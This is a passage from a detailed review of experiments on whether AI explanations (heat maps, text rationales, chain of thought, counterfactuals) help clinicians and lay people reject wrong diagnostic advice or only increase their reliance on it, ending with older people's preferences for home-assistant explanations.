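Text also made people more willing to overlook a poor explanation. When the AI's suggestion was right but its explanation was mostly incorrect, participants with text were 6.6 points more accurate than those with heat maps. This was mainly because they agreed with the AI more often, not because they judged its advice better. Across all cases, they agreed with it 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other three conditions.

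Poor heat maps seem to have made people more cautious. Among participants who correctly rejected a suggestion, the less correct a heat map was, the more useful they rated it. Strange heat maps gave no clear protection in Jabbour's trial, but the two results may not conflict, because Jabbour compared heat maps with no explanation, whereas the clearest advantage of heat maps in Kayser and colleagues' study was over text.

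Text and heat maps worked best together when right suggestions had good explanations and wrong suggestions had poor ones. In those cases, participants with both were 6.3 points more accurate than participants with no explanation. A benefit in these cases remained after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, while some of the other differences did not. Even before this correction, the results for text alone had weaker statistical support. A doctor cannot restrict herself to these cases, because to identify them she would already need to know whether the AI was right.

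Participants' preferences were a poor guide to safety. On average, they ranked text first and heat maps last, below no explanation. They also thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. A developer who relied on users' preferences would probably choose text over heat maps.

Participants spent about 43 seconds on each X-ray with a text explanation and 36 seconds without any explanation, so they did not skip the text. The extra time did not make them more accurate overall.

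### Could long experiments cause the problem?

Someone who judges dozens of similar cases in a row may get tired and start agreeing with the AI. Zhang, Tong and colleagues point out in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* that many experiments on AI advice give participants between 20 and 50 tasks. If participants stop checking the advice because they are bored, researchers may be measuring an effect of their study design.

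In one experiment, 47 people read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from a list of five. An AI suggested an occupation each time, and one in every five suggestions was wrong. Some participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted in colour the words that had influenced the suggestion. Some did all 50 tasks in one session, and others did ten sessions of five tasks, at least an hour apart.

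In the single session, people followed more of the wrong suggestions and spent less time on each task as they went on. The rate of following wrong suggestions rose by about 1.5 points with each block of five tasks, or roughly 13 points from the first block to the last. This supports the objection, but people in the short sessions did not follow fewer wrong suggestions, and in one analysis they followed more.

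The short sessions may not have been much of a rest, since participants complained about how many there were. People may also have come to trust the AI because it was usually right, which would happen in a hospital too. Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance overall. In the short sessions, over-reliance rose over time with explanations and fell slightly without them, but Zhang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few participants.

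If the objection is right, laboratory studies overstate how often people follow wrong advice. The comparison between explained and unexplained advice is more reliable, because both groups do the same number of tasks. Long series of tasks also don't easily explain the results in Wuhan, where students saw 15 cases, or in Jabbour's trial, where clinicians saw six with AI. Kayser's participants, who each saw 80 X-rays, were most at risk of fatigue. The researchers tried to limit it by enforcing three-minute breaks, varying the order of the conditions and doubling the pay of the best performers.

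Fatigue would matter more if it changed how people use explanations. A rested person might check a written argument against the patient's results, while a tired one might be reassured simply because there is an argument. Explanations would then do more harm when a radiologist reads screening mammograms all morning than when a family doctor consults an AI once a day. Researchers could test this by checking whether explanations of wrong advice do more harm late in a series of cases than at the start.

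## When do explanations help people tell good advice from bad?

Radiologists made more accurate diagnoses when a language model set out its reasoning step by step, but they did not get better at rejecting its wrong answers. Explanations that state what would have to change for the AI to give another answer may do more to help people reject wrong advice.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

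Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, for a total of 2,020 diagnoses. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, and each had a few lines about the patient and one or two CT or MRI scans. The radiologists typed their diagnoses in their own words.

The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups of 23 to 30 people. One group worked without AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4 as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a chain-of-thought explanation.

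Radiologists given chain-of-thought explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those given short answers (0.3 to 14.2). Neither the short answers nor the lists raised accuracy significantly above that of radiologists without AI.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI, which is one way to test this conclusion. It separates the rates by whether the AI's diagnosis and its reasons were right. For the list, it counts only the first diagnosis.

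| Form of advice | AI's accuracy | Followed right diagnosis: right reasons | Followed right diagnosis: wrong reasons | Followed wrong diagnosis: right reasons | Followed wrong diagnosis: wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

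When both the diagnosis and the reasons were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the advice that came with chain-of-thought explanations and 30.6% of the advice given as short answers. If the longer reasoning had helped radiologists spot errors, they should have followed clearly less of the advice that came with it. Chain of thought appears to prevent over-reliance only when compared with the list.

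Wrong reasoning does not seem to have made radiologists less willing to follow correct advice, either. When the AI's diagnosis was right, they followed it slightly more often with a wrong chain-of-thought explanation than with a right one. They may have recognised the diagnosis and paid little attention to the argument. But people who judge advice by its reasoning should become warier when the reasoning is wrong.

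These rates come from very few cases. Of the 20 cases, the AI's diagnosis was wrong in four with chain of thought and five with short answers, and the first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven. The formats did not always fail on the same cases, so some errors may have been easier to spot than others.

### Where did the extra accuracy come from?

Radiologists' accuracy was 7.2 points higher with chain of thought than with short answers, partly because the AI's advice was better. The AI was right in 16 of the 20 cases with chain of thought, instead of 15. If radiologists get 90% of cases right when the AI is right and a third when it is wrong, that one extra right answer would account for about 3 of the 7.2 points.

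Much of the rest probably came from radiologists following correct advice more often. They followed it in 91% to 94% of cases with chain of thought and in 81% to 90% with short answers, depending on whether the reasons were correct.

Spitzer and colleagues tried two ways of removing the effect of the AI's own accuracy. One was to adjust for whether each of the AI's diagnoses and explanations was right. After this adjustment, the odds of a right diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with chain of thought as with a short answer.

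The other analysis included only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy was 94.0% with chain of thought, 89.6% with short answers, 95.8% with the list and 77.6% without AI. The advantage of chain of thought was no longer significant, but this was a weak test. Judging by the percentages, it may have included only eight cases. Accuracy this high also suggests that the AI was right in nearly all of them, so the analysis provides very little evidence about how people respond to errors.

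Spitzer and colleagues also report that the advantage over short answers was not statistically significant once they adjusted for differences in the radiologists' experience and familiarity with technology.

The remaining evidence supports a more modest conclusion than the published one. Radiologists did better with chain-of-thought explanations than on their own, and probably somewhat better than with short answers. They seem to have followed more of the right advice and about the same share of the wrong advice. That is still better than the result in Khanna's study, where explanations led medical students to follow more of both the right and the wrong advice.

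The short answers did include some reasons, though. They averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for chain of thought, and the example in the paper links the patient's scans to the diagnosis. The experiment therefore compares long explanations with brief ones, and cannot show how the radiologists would have responded to a diagnosis alone.

### Why did the list mislead radiologists?

Radiologists given a list of possible diagnoses followed the first one in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. In three of those seven cases, the right diagnosis was second on the list. A list might be expected to make doctors more careful, because they routinely consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early.

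Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop thinking of others. This could explain errors in the four cases where the list left out the right diagnosis, but not in the three where the list included it.

Some of the wrong diagnoses may also have been close to the right one. In the paper's example, a woman had a melanoma of the eye and tumours elsewhere in her body. The chain-of-thought explanation gave metastatic ocular melanoma as the diagnosis, while the list began with metastatic carcinoma, a different type of cancer that had spread. A radiologist could easily accept metastatic carcinoma, but the researchers counted only fully correct diagnoses as right. The overall accuracy results were similar when they also gave credit for partly correct answers, but that does not show how many of the errors on the list were close to the right diagnosis.

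The radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, even though they followed far more wrong advice with the list than with the other two. As in Kayser's experiment, users' opinions did not reliably indicate safety.

### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested a system that marks part of a mole, as a heat map does, and names the feature it found there. For example, it might report black dots at the edge of a mole and outline them on the image. This resembles the combination of text and heat maps that Kayser and colleagues tested on chest X-rays.

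The system diagnosed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, if it detected at least two features typical of melanoma, so its explanation faithfully reported the features behind the diagnosis. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a review, found explanations that used concepts familiar to dermatologists, such as these features, in only eight of roughly 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer.

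In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles, first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that each clinician diagnosed correctly.

Clinicians' balanced accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis, and 73.2% with both the diagnosis and an explanation. The increase from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI's diagnoses by about 18%.

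When the AI was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. This increase of about 5 points could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9 points), but there is no evidence here that explanations helped clinicians spot errors. Telling clinicians how certain the system was did not make them more discerning either, as their average trust rating was 6.95 when certainty was high and 6.96 when it was low.

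One possible reason is that dermatologists often disagree about which features matter. Chanda and colleagues measured how much the features selected for the same image overlapped, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). The average was 0.28 between pairs of clinicians and 0.27 between clinicians and the AI. A dermatologist who disagrees with the AI's choice of features would often disagree with a colleague's too, so the mismatch is only weak evidence that the AI is wrong.

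The group's next experiment had a better result. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, showed 76 dermatologists 16 images with an AI's diagnosis and asked for their own. At least two weeks later, the dermatologists diagnosed the same images again, this time with the AI's explanations as well. Average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, which is equivalent to each dermatologist correctly diagnosing less than half an image more out of 16, on average. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

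The explanations always came second, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Nobody told the dermatologists that they were seeing the same images again, and the researchers cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly. But people can get better at using a system without remembering individual images. The researchers could have separated the effect of practice from that of the explanations by showing half of the dermatologists the explanations first.

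The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes and counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one point. The dermatologists averaged 19.6 fixations when they disagreed with the AI and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages rose to 22.7 and 16.7, perhaps only because there was more on the screen to look at. When the AI was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the two phases.

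Several changes could explain why accuracy improved in the second experiment but not the first. The system was more accurate, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust after each diagnosis. The new version also showed only its highest-confidence explanation, while the earlier one showed every feature it detected. However, it predicted the diagnosis separately from the features, so the features were no longer necessarily the reason for the diagnosis.

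### How much should an explanation include?

Li and colleagues varied the number of features in an AI's explanation of its diagnosis. Doctors saw the AI's diagnosis and could then revise their own. Explanations improved their performance and reduced their tendency to overestimate the chance that a patient had the disease. The doctors were more likely to follow the AI when its explanation contained 3 features than when it contained 10 or 30.

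The researchers attribute this to choice overload, or having too many options or too much information to weigh. Three features may still not be the safest number, because doctors who follow more advice may also follow more errors. A short list also makes it harder to tell what the AI left out, such as the kidney result in the anticoagulant example, though a doctor reading a list of 30 facts would be less likely to notice that one was missing.

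A study of breast images also gives some reason to keep explanations short. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists and oncologists, to classify images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians worked first without AI and then with four versions of a system that was 81% accurate in testing. Each version showed more information than the last.

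| Information from the AI | Clinicians' accuracy | Change from classification alone |
|---|---|---|
| Classification alone | 73.6% | – |
| With probabilities | 74.1% | +0.5 points (not significant) |
| With probabilities and the tumour's location | 66.3% | −7.3 points |
| With areas of high and low confidence in the location as well | 66.8% | −6.8 points |

The most detailed version also took longer to use than the classification alone, and clinicians found it harder to understand. They agreed with it slightly less often, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from rejecting correct advice. But when the researchers first added the tumour's location, accuracy fell just as much and agreement did not fall. Because Rezaeian and colleagues did not analyse correct and incorrect advice separately, it is hard to tell whether the explanations caused over-reliance, under-reliance or neither.

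It is also uncertain whether the extra information caused the fall in accuracy. Everyone used the versions in the same order and had judged 30 images before the tumour's location appeared, so fatigue could have played a part. Each person judged only ten images per version, so a loss of 7 percentage points is less than one image per person. The study is a reason to test extra detail before adding it, but it does not show that marking a tumour's location on a scan is generally harmful.

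### Explanations of what would change the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the AI to give another answer. Suppose an AI rates a stroke patient's arm exercise as badly done. The explanation might be that it would have rated the movement as normal if she had kept her shoulder level. A therapist can then check her shoulder, and if it was level all along, the AI has made a mistake.

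If an explanation only highlights the shoulder as important, the therapist knows where to look but not what she should find there. The counterfactual gives her a more precise claim to test, which could make checking easier. It helps only if she can see the shoulder clearly and knows how it should move.

*Understanding the effect of counterfactual explanations on trust* (Lee and Chew, 2023) tested whether counterfactual explanations would make people review an AI's suggestions more analytically. Therapists and lay people judged stroke patients' rehabilitation exercises with help from an AI. The researchers compared counterfactuals with explanations that highlighted the features most important to the AI's judgement.

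The F1 score, used here to measure performance, combines the share of relevant cases a person identifies with the share of their identifications that are correct. The table shows how far scores fell when people received wrong advice.

| Participants | Fall with highlighted features | Fall with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 18.0 points | 14.0 points |
| Therapists | 8.6 points | 2.8 points |

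With counterfactuals, the drop in performance from wrong advice was therefore 4.0 points smaller for lay people and 5.8 points smaller for therapists. Lee and Chew see counterfactuals as a way to reduce over-reliance. Their comparison measures the effect of wrong advice directly, so it is more relevant to over-reliance than the overall accuracy scores from dermatology. But it compares two kinds of explanation, so it does not show that a counterfactual is better than no explanation. Even with counterfactuals, people did worse when the advice was wrong.

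Counterfactual explanations don't always change how often people rely on an AI. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested two kinds, comparing each with giving no explanation. A point counterfactual gives one value that would change the AI's answer, such as a blood pressure of 150. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as a blood pressure between 140 and 160. Only the interval kind significantly increased how often people relied on the AI.

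That effect disappeared when the researchers hid some of the most important information about the case. People then relied on the AI in most cases, whether or not they had an explanation. This makes sense, because a person who can't see a patient's blood pressure can't check a statement about it. However, the researchers counted greater reliance as a sign of trust, not of better judgement.

Another approach is to give reasons against the AI's answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested these counter-explanations when people's trust in the AI was high. It reports that over-reliance fell by 10% to 23% across its tasks, and that the accuracy of people's final decisions improved by 8% to 20%.

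Counter-explanations were less useful when people saw them every time. In one task, people whose trust was high did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none. The researchers suggest that people examine counter-explanations less closely once they expect them. If so, a clinical system would have to work out when a doctor's trust was too high. It could ask her to rate her trust after each recommendation, but that would take time, and she might come to answer without much thought.

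### Do explanations improve reliance or only trust?

Reviews contain more evidence about trust than about reliance. In a thesis that includes a systematic review of clinicians' trust in AI, Rosenbacke (2025) reports that clinicians trusted AI more when it explained its advice, but that explanations could also lead to over-reliance. He identifies a gap in research on how to adjust trust so that relying on AI makes clinicians more accurate.

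In a larger review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) examined 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or ways of communicating uncertainty. Thirty-eight of these reported that features such as heat maps, similar cases or confidence scores made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. Twenty-two, including at least seven of the 38, found that the form of explanation mattered, with some forms increasing mental effort or over-reliance.

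Accuracy can rise even while people accept more wrong advice, as it did with Khanna's students, so the 38 studies out of 53 can't all be counted as cases where explanations improved reliance. Some of the 53 studies tested confidence scores or other signs of uncertainty instead of reasons for the advice.

The way researchers measure trust makes this question harder to answer. Of the 140 studies in Strong and colleagues' review, 57 measured trust explicitly, and 41 of those relied mainly on self-reports. Fewer observed behaviour or measured whether trust matched the AI's performance. Jackson's earlier review had the same problem, so neither review shows how often explanations improve reliance.

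## Does expertise protect people from a misleading explanation?

Expertise probably offers some protection, because experts can check an explanation against what they already know. The best-known recent evidence for this, from research on skin disease, is weaker than it appears. The physicians seemed to withstand wrong advice, but they were right so rarely on their own that wrong advice could hardly have lowered their accuracy.

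*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a 2025 preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues, describes two experiments, one with 623 lay people and one with 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the research in August 2026. The main figures in Columbia DBMI's account of the published article match those in the preprint, which gives more detail.

### Lay people judging moles

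After a short lesson on the signs of melanoma, each lay participant looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier also gave an answer for each photograph. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier got ten of the 12 right, close to its accuracy in testing.

Some participants saw only the classifier's answer and its confidence. Others saw the answer with a heat map, with three similar images that had the same diagnosis, or with a written rationale from GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that can process images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's answer and asked it to list the reasons briefly, so its rationale could not show how the classifier had reached that answer. GPT-4V produced rationales for wrong answers as well as right ones.

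On average, AI raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Nearly all of the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points. On melanomas it rose by 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The table shows the change in accuracy for each type of explanation, in percentage points.

| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
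|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. This suggests that explanations made people follow the AI more often without making them better at judging it. Compared with no explanation, the written rationale widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6). Neither the extra benefit nor the extra harm was statistically significant on its own.

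Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative the explanations were. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people shown written rationales gained about 11 points more than those shown heat maps and 9 points more than those shown similar images. Lay people seem to have found the text persuasive regardless of its quality.

Text explanations that the dermatologists rated highly could also mislead. When one of these accompanied a wrong AI answer, people who saw the text did 12 points worse than people who saw heat maps. In Kayser's experiment with chest X-rays, mostly correct statements similarly drew people towards a wrong answer. GPT-4V rarely invented signs of disease, but it often cited signs that were unclear or only partly present. For example, when the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match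 the other.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4V may have sounded confident because they told it to list only signs it was certain of and to say nothing else. A rationale that also included the evidence against the diagnosis might have misled fewer people.

### When does a written rationale do more good than harm?

The answer depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with no explanation, the rationale added 4.8 points when the AI was right (13.4 − 8.6) and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the rationale gives higher average accuracy when

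4.8*p* > 6.5(1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above 6.5 / 11.3, or about 58%. The AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time. Over 1,000 images, the rationale would add about 40 right answers in the 833 cases where the AI was right, and remove about 11 in the 167 where it was wrong. Average accuracy would rise by about 3 points even though people accepted more of the AI's errors.

An AI that is right 58% of the time would still be worse than no AI. On the same figures, AI with a rationale must be right more than 61% of the time to improve on people's own judgement, and AI without one more than 63%. Any AI accurate enough to be worth using would therefore appear to benefit from a rationale, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy would always include one.

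The 58% figure is a rough estimate, since the extra gain and the extra loss could each be due to chance. It also depends on people responding to the AI the same way if it made more mistakes, but they might become more suspicious.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious. With an AI that is right 83% of the time, the rationale would lose its advantage if each right answer it took away did nearly four times as much harm as each one it added did good. That is possible with skin cancer, because AI mainly helped people recognise harmless moles. This could spare them worry and a visit to the doctor, but a lost right answer could mean a missed melanoma.

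### Physicians with little accuracy to lose

The 153 physicians, who had six years of experience on average, had a harder task. They looked at 12 photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, without a medical history or a chance to examine the patient. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but only because the researchers had chosen photographs to produce that rate. In testing, its balanced accuracy on the four diseases that made up most of the experiment was 48%.

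Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI raised that by 21.5 points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed with any type of explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own training instead of the wrong advice.

That conclusion is hard to support because so few of the physicians' initial diagnoses were correct. Only physicians who gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's could show a fall in accuracy, and random assignment would have put about 19 of them in each explanation group. Each physician received wrong advice on two or three photographs, or about 48 cases per group. At 11.5% accuracy, the physicians would have been right in only five or six of those cases before seeing the AI's advice.

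The experiment provides little evidence about whether explanations mislead physicians. When the AI was wrong, physicians given written rationales were 2.8 points more accurate than those given no explanation, but the confidence interval runs from 9.3 points less accurate to 14.9 points more accurate. A 9.3-point loss would eliminate most of the physicians' accuracy in these cases.

Accuracy also cannot show whether a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with another wrong one from the AI. Suppose a patient has skin lymphoma, the physician first diagnoses ringworm, and the AI suggests eczema. If she changes her answer to eczema, she has followed wrong advice, but her accuracy score stays the same. Measuring how often physicians switch to the AI's wrong answer would capture this change.

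The physicians also made limited use of right advice. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time. Copying the AI would have raised that to about 79%. One of their three diagnoses was right in about 60% of cases, so they probably often listed the AI's answer second or third. Some of their apparent resistance to errors may have been a general reluctance to put the AI's answer first.

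Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with a prediction alone. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 points when they also saw a written rationale, but this difference could be due to chance.

The rationale did help physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with a rationale and 0.08 without AI.

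### Medical students on the same task

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who seemed to rely on the AI more than the physicians did, whether its advice was right or wrong. Both groups had the same task, so its difficulty alone cannot explain the difference.

The researchers classed participants as "deferential" if they gave right answers only when the AI was also right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease, which suggests that knowledge of the task matters as well as medical training.

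But this measure can classify people as deferential when they only lack skill. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three in four chance of being wrong on every photograph that the AI got wrong, and the researchers would then normally count her as deferential. If students were less accurate than physicians when neither group used AI, a larger share of students would be classed as deferential even if they relied on the AI no more than physicians did.

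Zewe also reports that the most deferential people were the least accurate without AI, and the same problem affects this finding. Among lay people, the deferential group was right 65.8% of the time before seeing the AI's answers, and the rest were right 72.5% of the time. Some of that difference comes from how deference was defined, because a person who can spot a melanoma that the AI misses is both more accurate and less likely to be classed as deferential.

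In the preprint, the deferential share was 16.4 percentage points lower among people with 10 to 20 years of clinical experience than among those with one to three years. It was only 3 or 4 points lower among those with 5 to 10 years or more than 20 years, and neither difference was statistically significant. Columbia DBMI's account states that resistance to wrong advice increased directly with clinical experience, but the preprint's results show a less consistent pattern.

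Physicians who did better on three short puzzles were also less likely to be deferential. One puzzle was to work out when a patch of mould covered half a loaf of bread, if it doubled in size every day and covered the whole loaf in 40 days. The tempting answer is 20 days, but the correct answer is 39. A habit of checking their first answer may therefore protect people too, although this result depends on the same flawed measure.

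The comparison with students gives some evidence that expertise protects people from wrong advice. But it combines all four ways of presenting that advice, so it cannot show whether explanations in particular misled students more than experts.

### Does seeing the AI's answer first matter?

In both experiments, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to answer before seeing the AI's advice and others to see it from the start. They later hid the advice from the second group and asked them to reconsider. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. It differed by 0.5 points among lay people and 2.0 points among physicians, and neither difference was statistically significant.

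More people were deferential when the AI's answer came first. Among lay people, the share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the increases were not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, in the group with written rationales. After adjustment, that rise was 12.1 points and also not significant (confidence interval −4.4 to 28.6).

Xu told Columbia DBMI that physicians deferred particularly strongly to written rationales when these were shown first. But with about 19 physicians in each group, a difference of 19 percentage points is only about four people. The results on order are a good reason to run a larger experiment, but they are not "clear evidence", as Xu and colleagues call them, that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

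### Why were other experts misled?

Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram study. In Khanna's study, explanations of wrong advice did the most harm to competent but hesitant students. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) cites another example, in which explanations of wrong predictions led clinicians to make worse decisions about antidepressants.

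Xu's physicians appear to be an exception, most likely because their accuracy was so low to begin with. In Jabbour's trial, a biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. A drop of the same size would have left Xu's physicians with almost no right answers.

The type of error may matter too. The very experienced readers in the brain-scan study were not misled when the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. An expert can look at the marked spot and see a normal artery. A wrong BI-RADS category is harder to check because it sums up a whole mammogram and may be only one step from the right category. Expertise might therefore protect people mainly when the AI makes a specific claim that they can check quickly. This would fit Fok and Weld's argument about verification, but nobody has tested it by giving the same experts both types of error.

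Another possible reason, which Xu suggests in Zewe's article, is that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. But many of the lay people in his experiment had also answered before they saw the AI's advice, and wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. Having an answer in mind evidently doesn't protect people who lack the knowledge to defend it.

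Even clinicians who have that knowledge may be more vulnerable to wrong advice when they see it before making their own judgment. The radiologists in the mammogram study saw the suggested category with the image, whereas Xu's apparently resistant physicians had already given their own diagnosis. But the order cannot explain all of the conflict between the studies, because clinicians in the first dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues also answered first and still agreed with most of the AI's wrong diagnoses. Some of these clinicians would have made the same mistakes without the AI.

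### Clinicians who respond in opposite ways

An average for a group of experts can hide large differences between them. Nicolson and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Each judged 65 images alone, then 65 with an AI's estimate, then 65 with an estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with similar parts of images from the AI's training data. For example, it might support an estimate of 30 weeks by showing that the fetus looks like another 30-week fetus.

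Without the AI, the clinicians' estimates were wrong by an average of 23.5 days. Seeing the AI's estimates reduced this error to 15.7 days, and adding explanations reduced it to 14.3, but the second improvement was not statistically significant. Some clinicians did worse with explanations than with the estimate alone. The AI's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better, on average, by accepting every estimate.

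One clinician agreed with 49% of the AI's estimates before the explanations and 98% afterwards. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with every estimate in both stages. Overall agreement rose only from 70% to 73%, so the group average doesn't show how much the explanations changed some clinicians' responses.

Nicolson and colleagues counted a clinician's reliance as appropriate if she relied on the AI when its estimate was better than hers, or did not rely on it when its estimate was worse. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. With explanations, clinicians under-relied on the AI about twice as often as they over-relied on it.

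The explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident but, unlike those in Chanda's experiment, did not increase their trust in the AI. By the end of the study, the clinicians were less comfortable with the idea of using such a system at work. The researchers suggest that the explanations did not match how some clinicians judged the images.

The clinicians' age, years of experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit from explanations. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed an effect of experience. The participants were also less expert in this task than their job titles suggest, because sonographers normally estimate a fetus's age from measurements and had no training in judging it by eye.

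Clinicians who found the explanations more helpful also tended to improve more, and no other factor predicted who benefited. But the researchers asked for their opinions after they had used the explanations, so a hospital could not have used the answers to decide in advance who should see one.

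## What explanations do older people want, and do they help them catch errors?

In interviews, older people wanted a home assistant to give short, factual reasons when their safety was at stake, and most distrusted bare confidence scores. But the interviews and the larger experiment that followed tested only preferences. Nobody received wrong advice, so it is unclear whether any of these explanations would help an older person notice a mistaken reminder or a false alarm.

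### Reasons for reminders and reasons for alarms

In *Categorizing Sources of Information for Explanations in Conversational AI Systems*, Mathur, Mynatt and Zubatiy (2024) sorted the information a home assistant can use to explain a message into four kinds: past conversations with the user, sensor readings, inferences about what the user has been doing, and the system's internal workings, such as a confidence score.

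For *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025) showed all four kinds to 23 people aged 65 to 78. According to the paper, they were 11 couples and one woman whose partner had to withdraw, although a Georgia Tech news release (2026) describes them as living alone. Twelve had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking less severe than dementia, and the other 11 were their partners.

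Participants looked at storyboards in which a robot called Rosey gave an older person a reminder or an emergency alert, and the person asked why. When Rosey warned of smoke in the kitchen, for example, it gave one of these reasons:

- The person had mentioned leaving the stove on last week.
- The smoke detector had gone off and the kitchen was unusually hot.
- The person had gone to the laundry room while food was cooking.
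- Rosey was 95% confident that it had detected smoke.

For everyday reminders, explanations that drew on past conversations received the largest share of favourable ratings. One woman said they made Rosey sound like "a motherly figure". In emergencies, explanations based on sensor readings did best. Participants wanted to know what was happening and what to do, and one man said he would be angry if Rosey spoke too sweetly while his kitchen might be on fire.

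Confidence scores did worst in both situations. One woman wanted to know what a 92% score was based on. A man said he could accept a number for something objective, such as whether he had taken his pill, but would still want more than that. In the Georgia Tech news release, Mathur says younger people, unlike older people, tend to rely too much on numerical confidence. Her study had no younger participants, so it can't show this difference.

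A larger experiment partly confirmed these preferences. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) showed 140 older Americans storyboards of a voice assistant. When the storyboard showed an emergency, participants rated explanations that cited sensor readings higher than those that cited past conversations, by 0.25 points for trust and 0.36 for reliance on five-point scales. For everyday reminders, they rated the two kinds about equally, whereas the interviewees had preferred explanations that cited past conversations.

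People who had a real robot in their homes were less consistent about what they wanted. Love, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Explain*, had a robot fetch objects for eight people with an average age of 82. They made it fail twice, once when it tried to pick up the object and once when something blocked its path. Participants generally wanted the robot to say little, but after a failure they wanted to know the cause so that they could fix the problem.

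Six of them later met in two discussion groups. One group liked longer explanations because a talking robot kept them company. The other group would have preferred no explanations, even after a failure. Some people had changed their minds since the home visit, so if a robot asked its owner only once how much explanation she wanted, her answer might soon be out of date.

The robot's failures were also obvious, because it came back without the object. Wrong advice about a medicine gives no such sign.

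### A pill and a drawer that stayed shut

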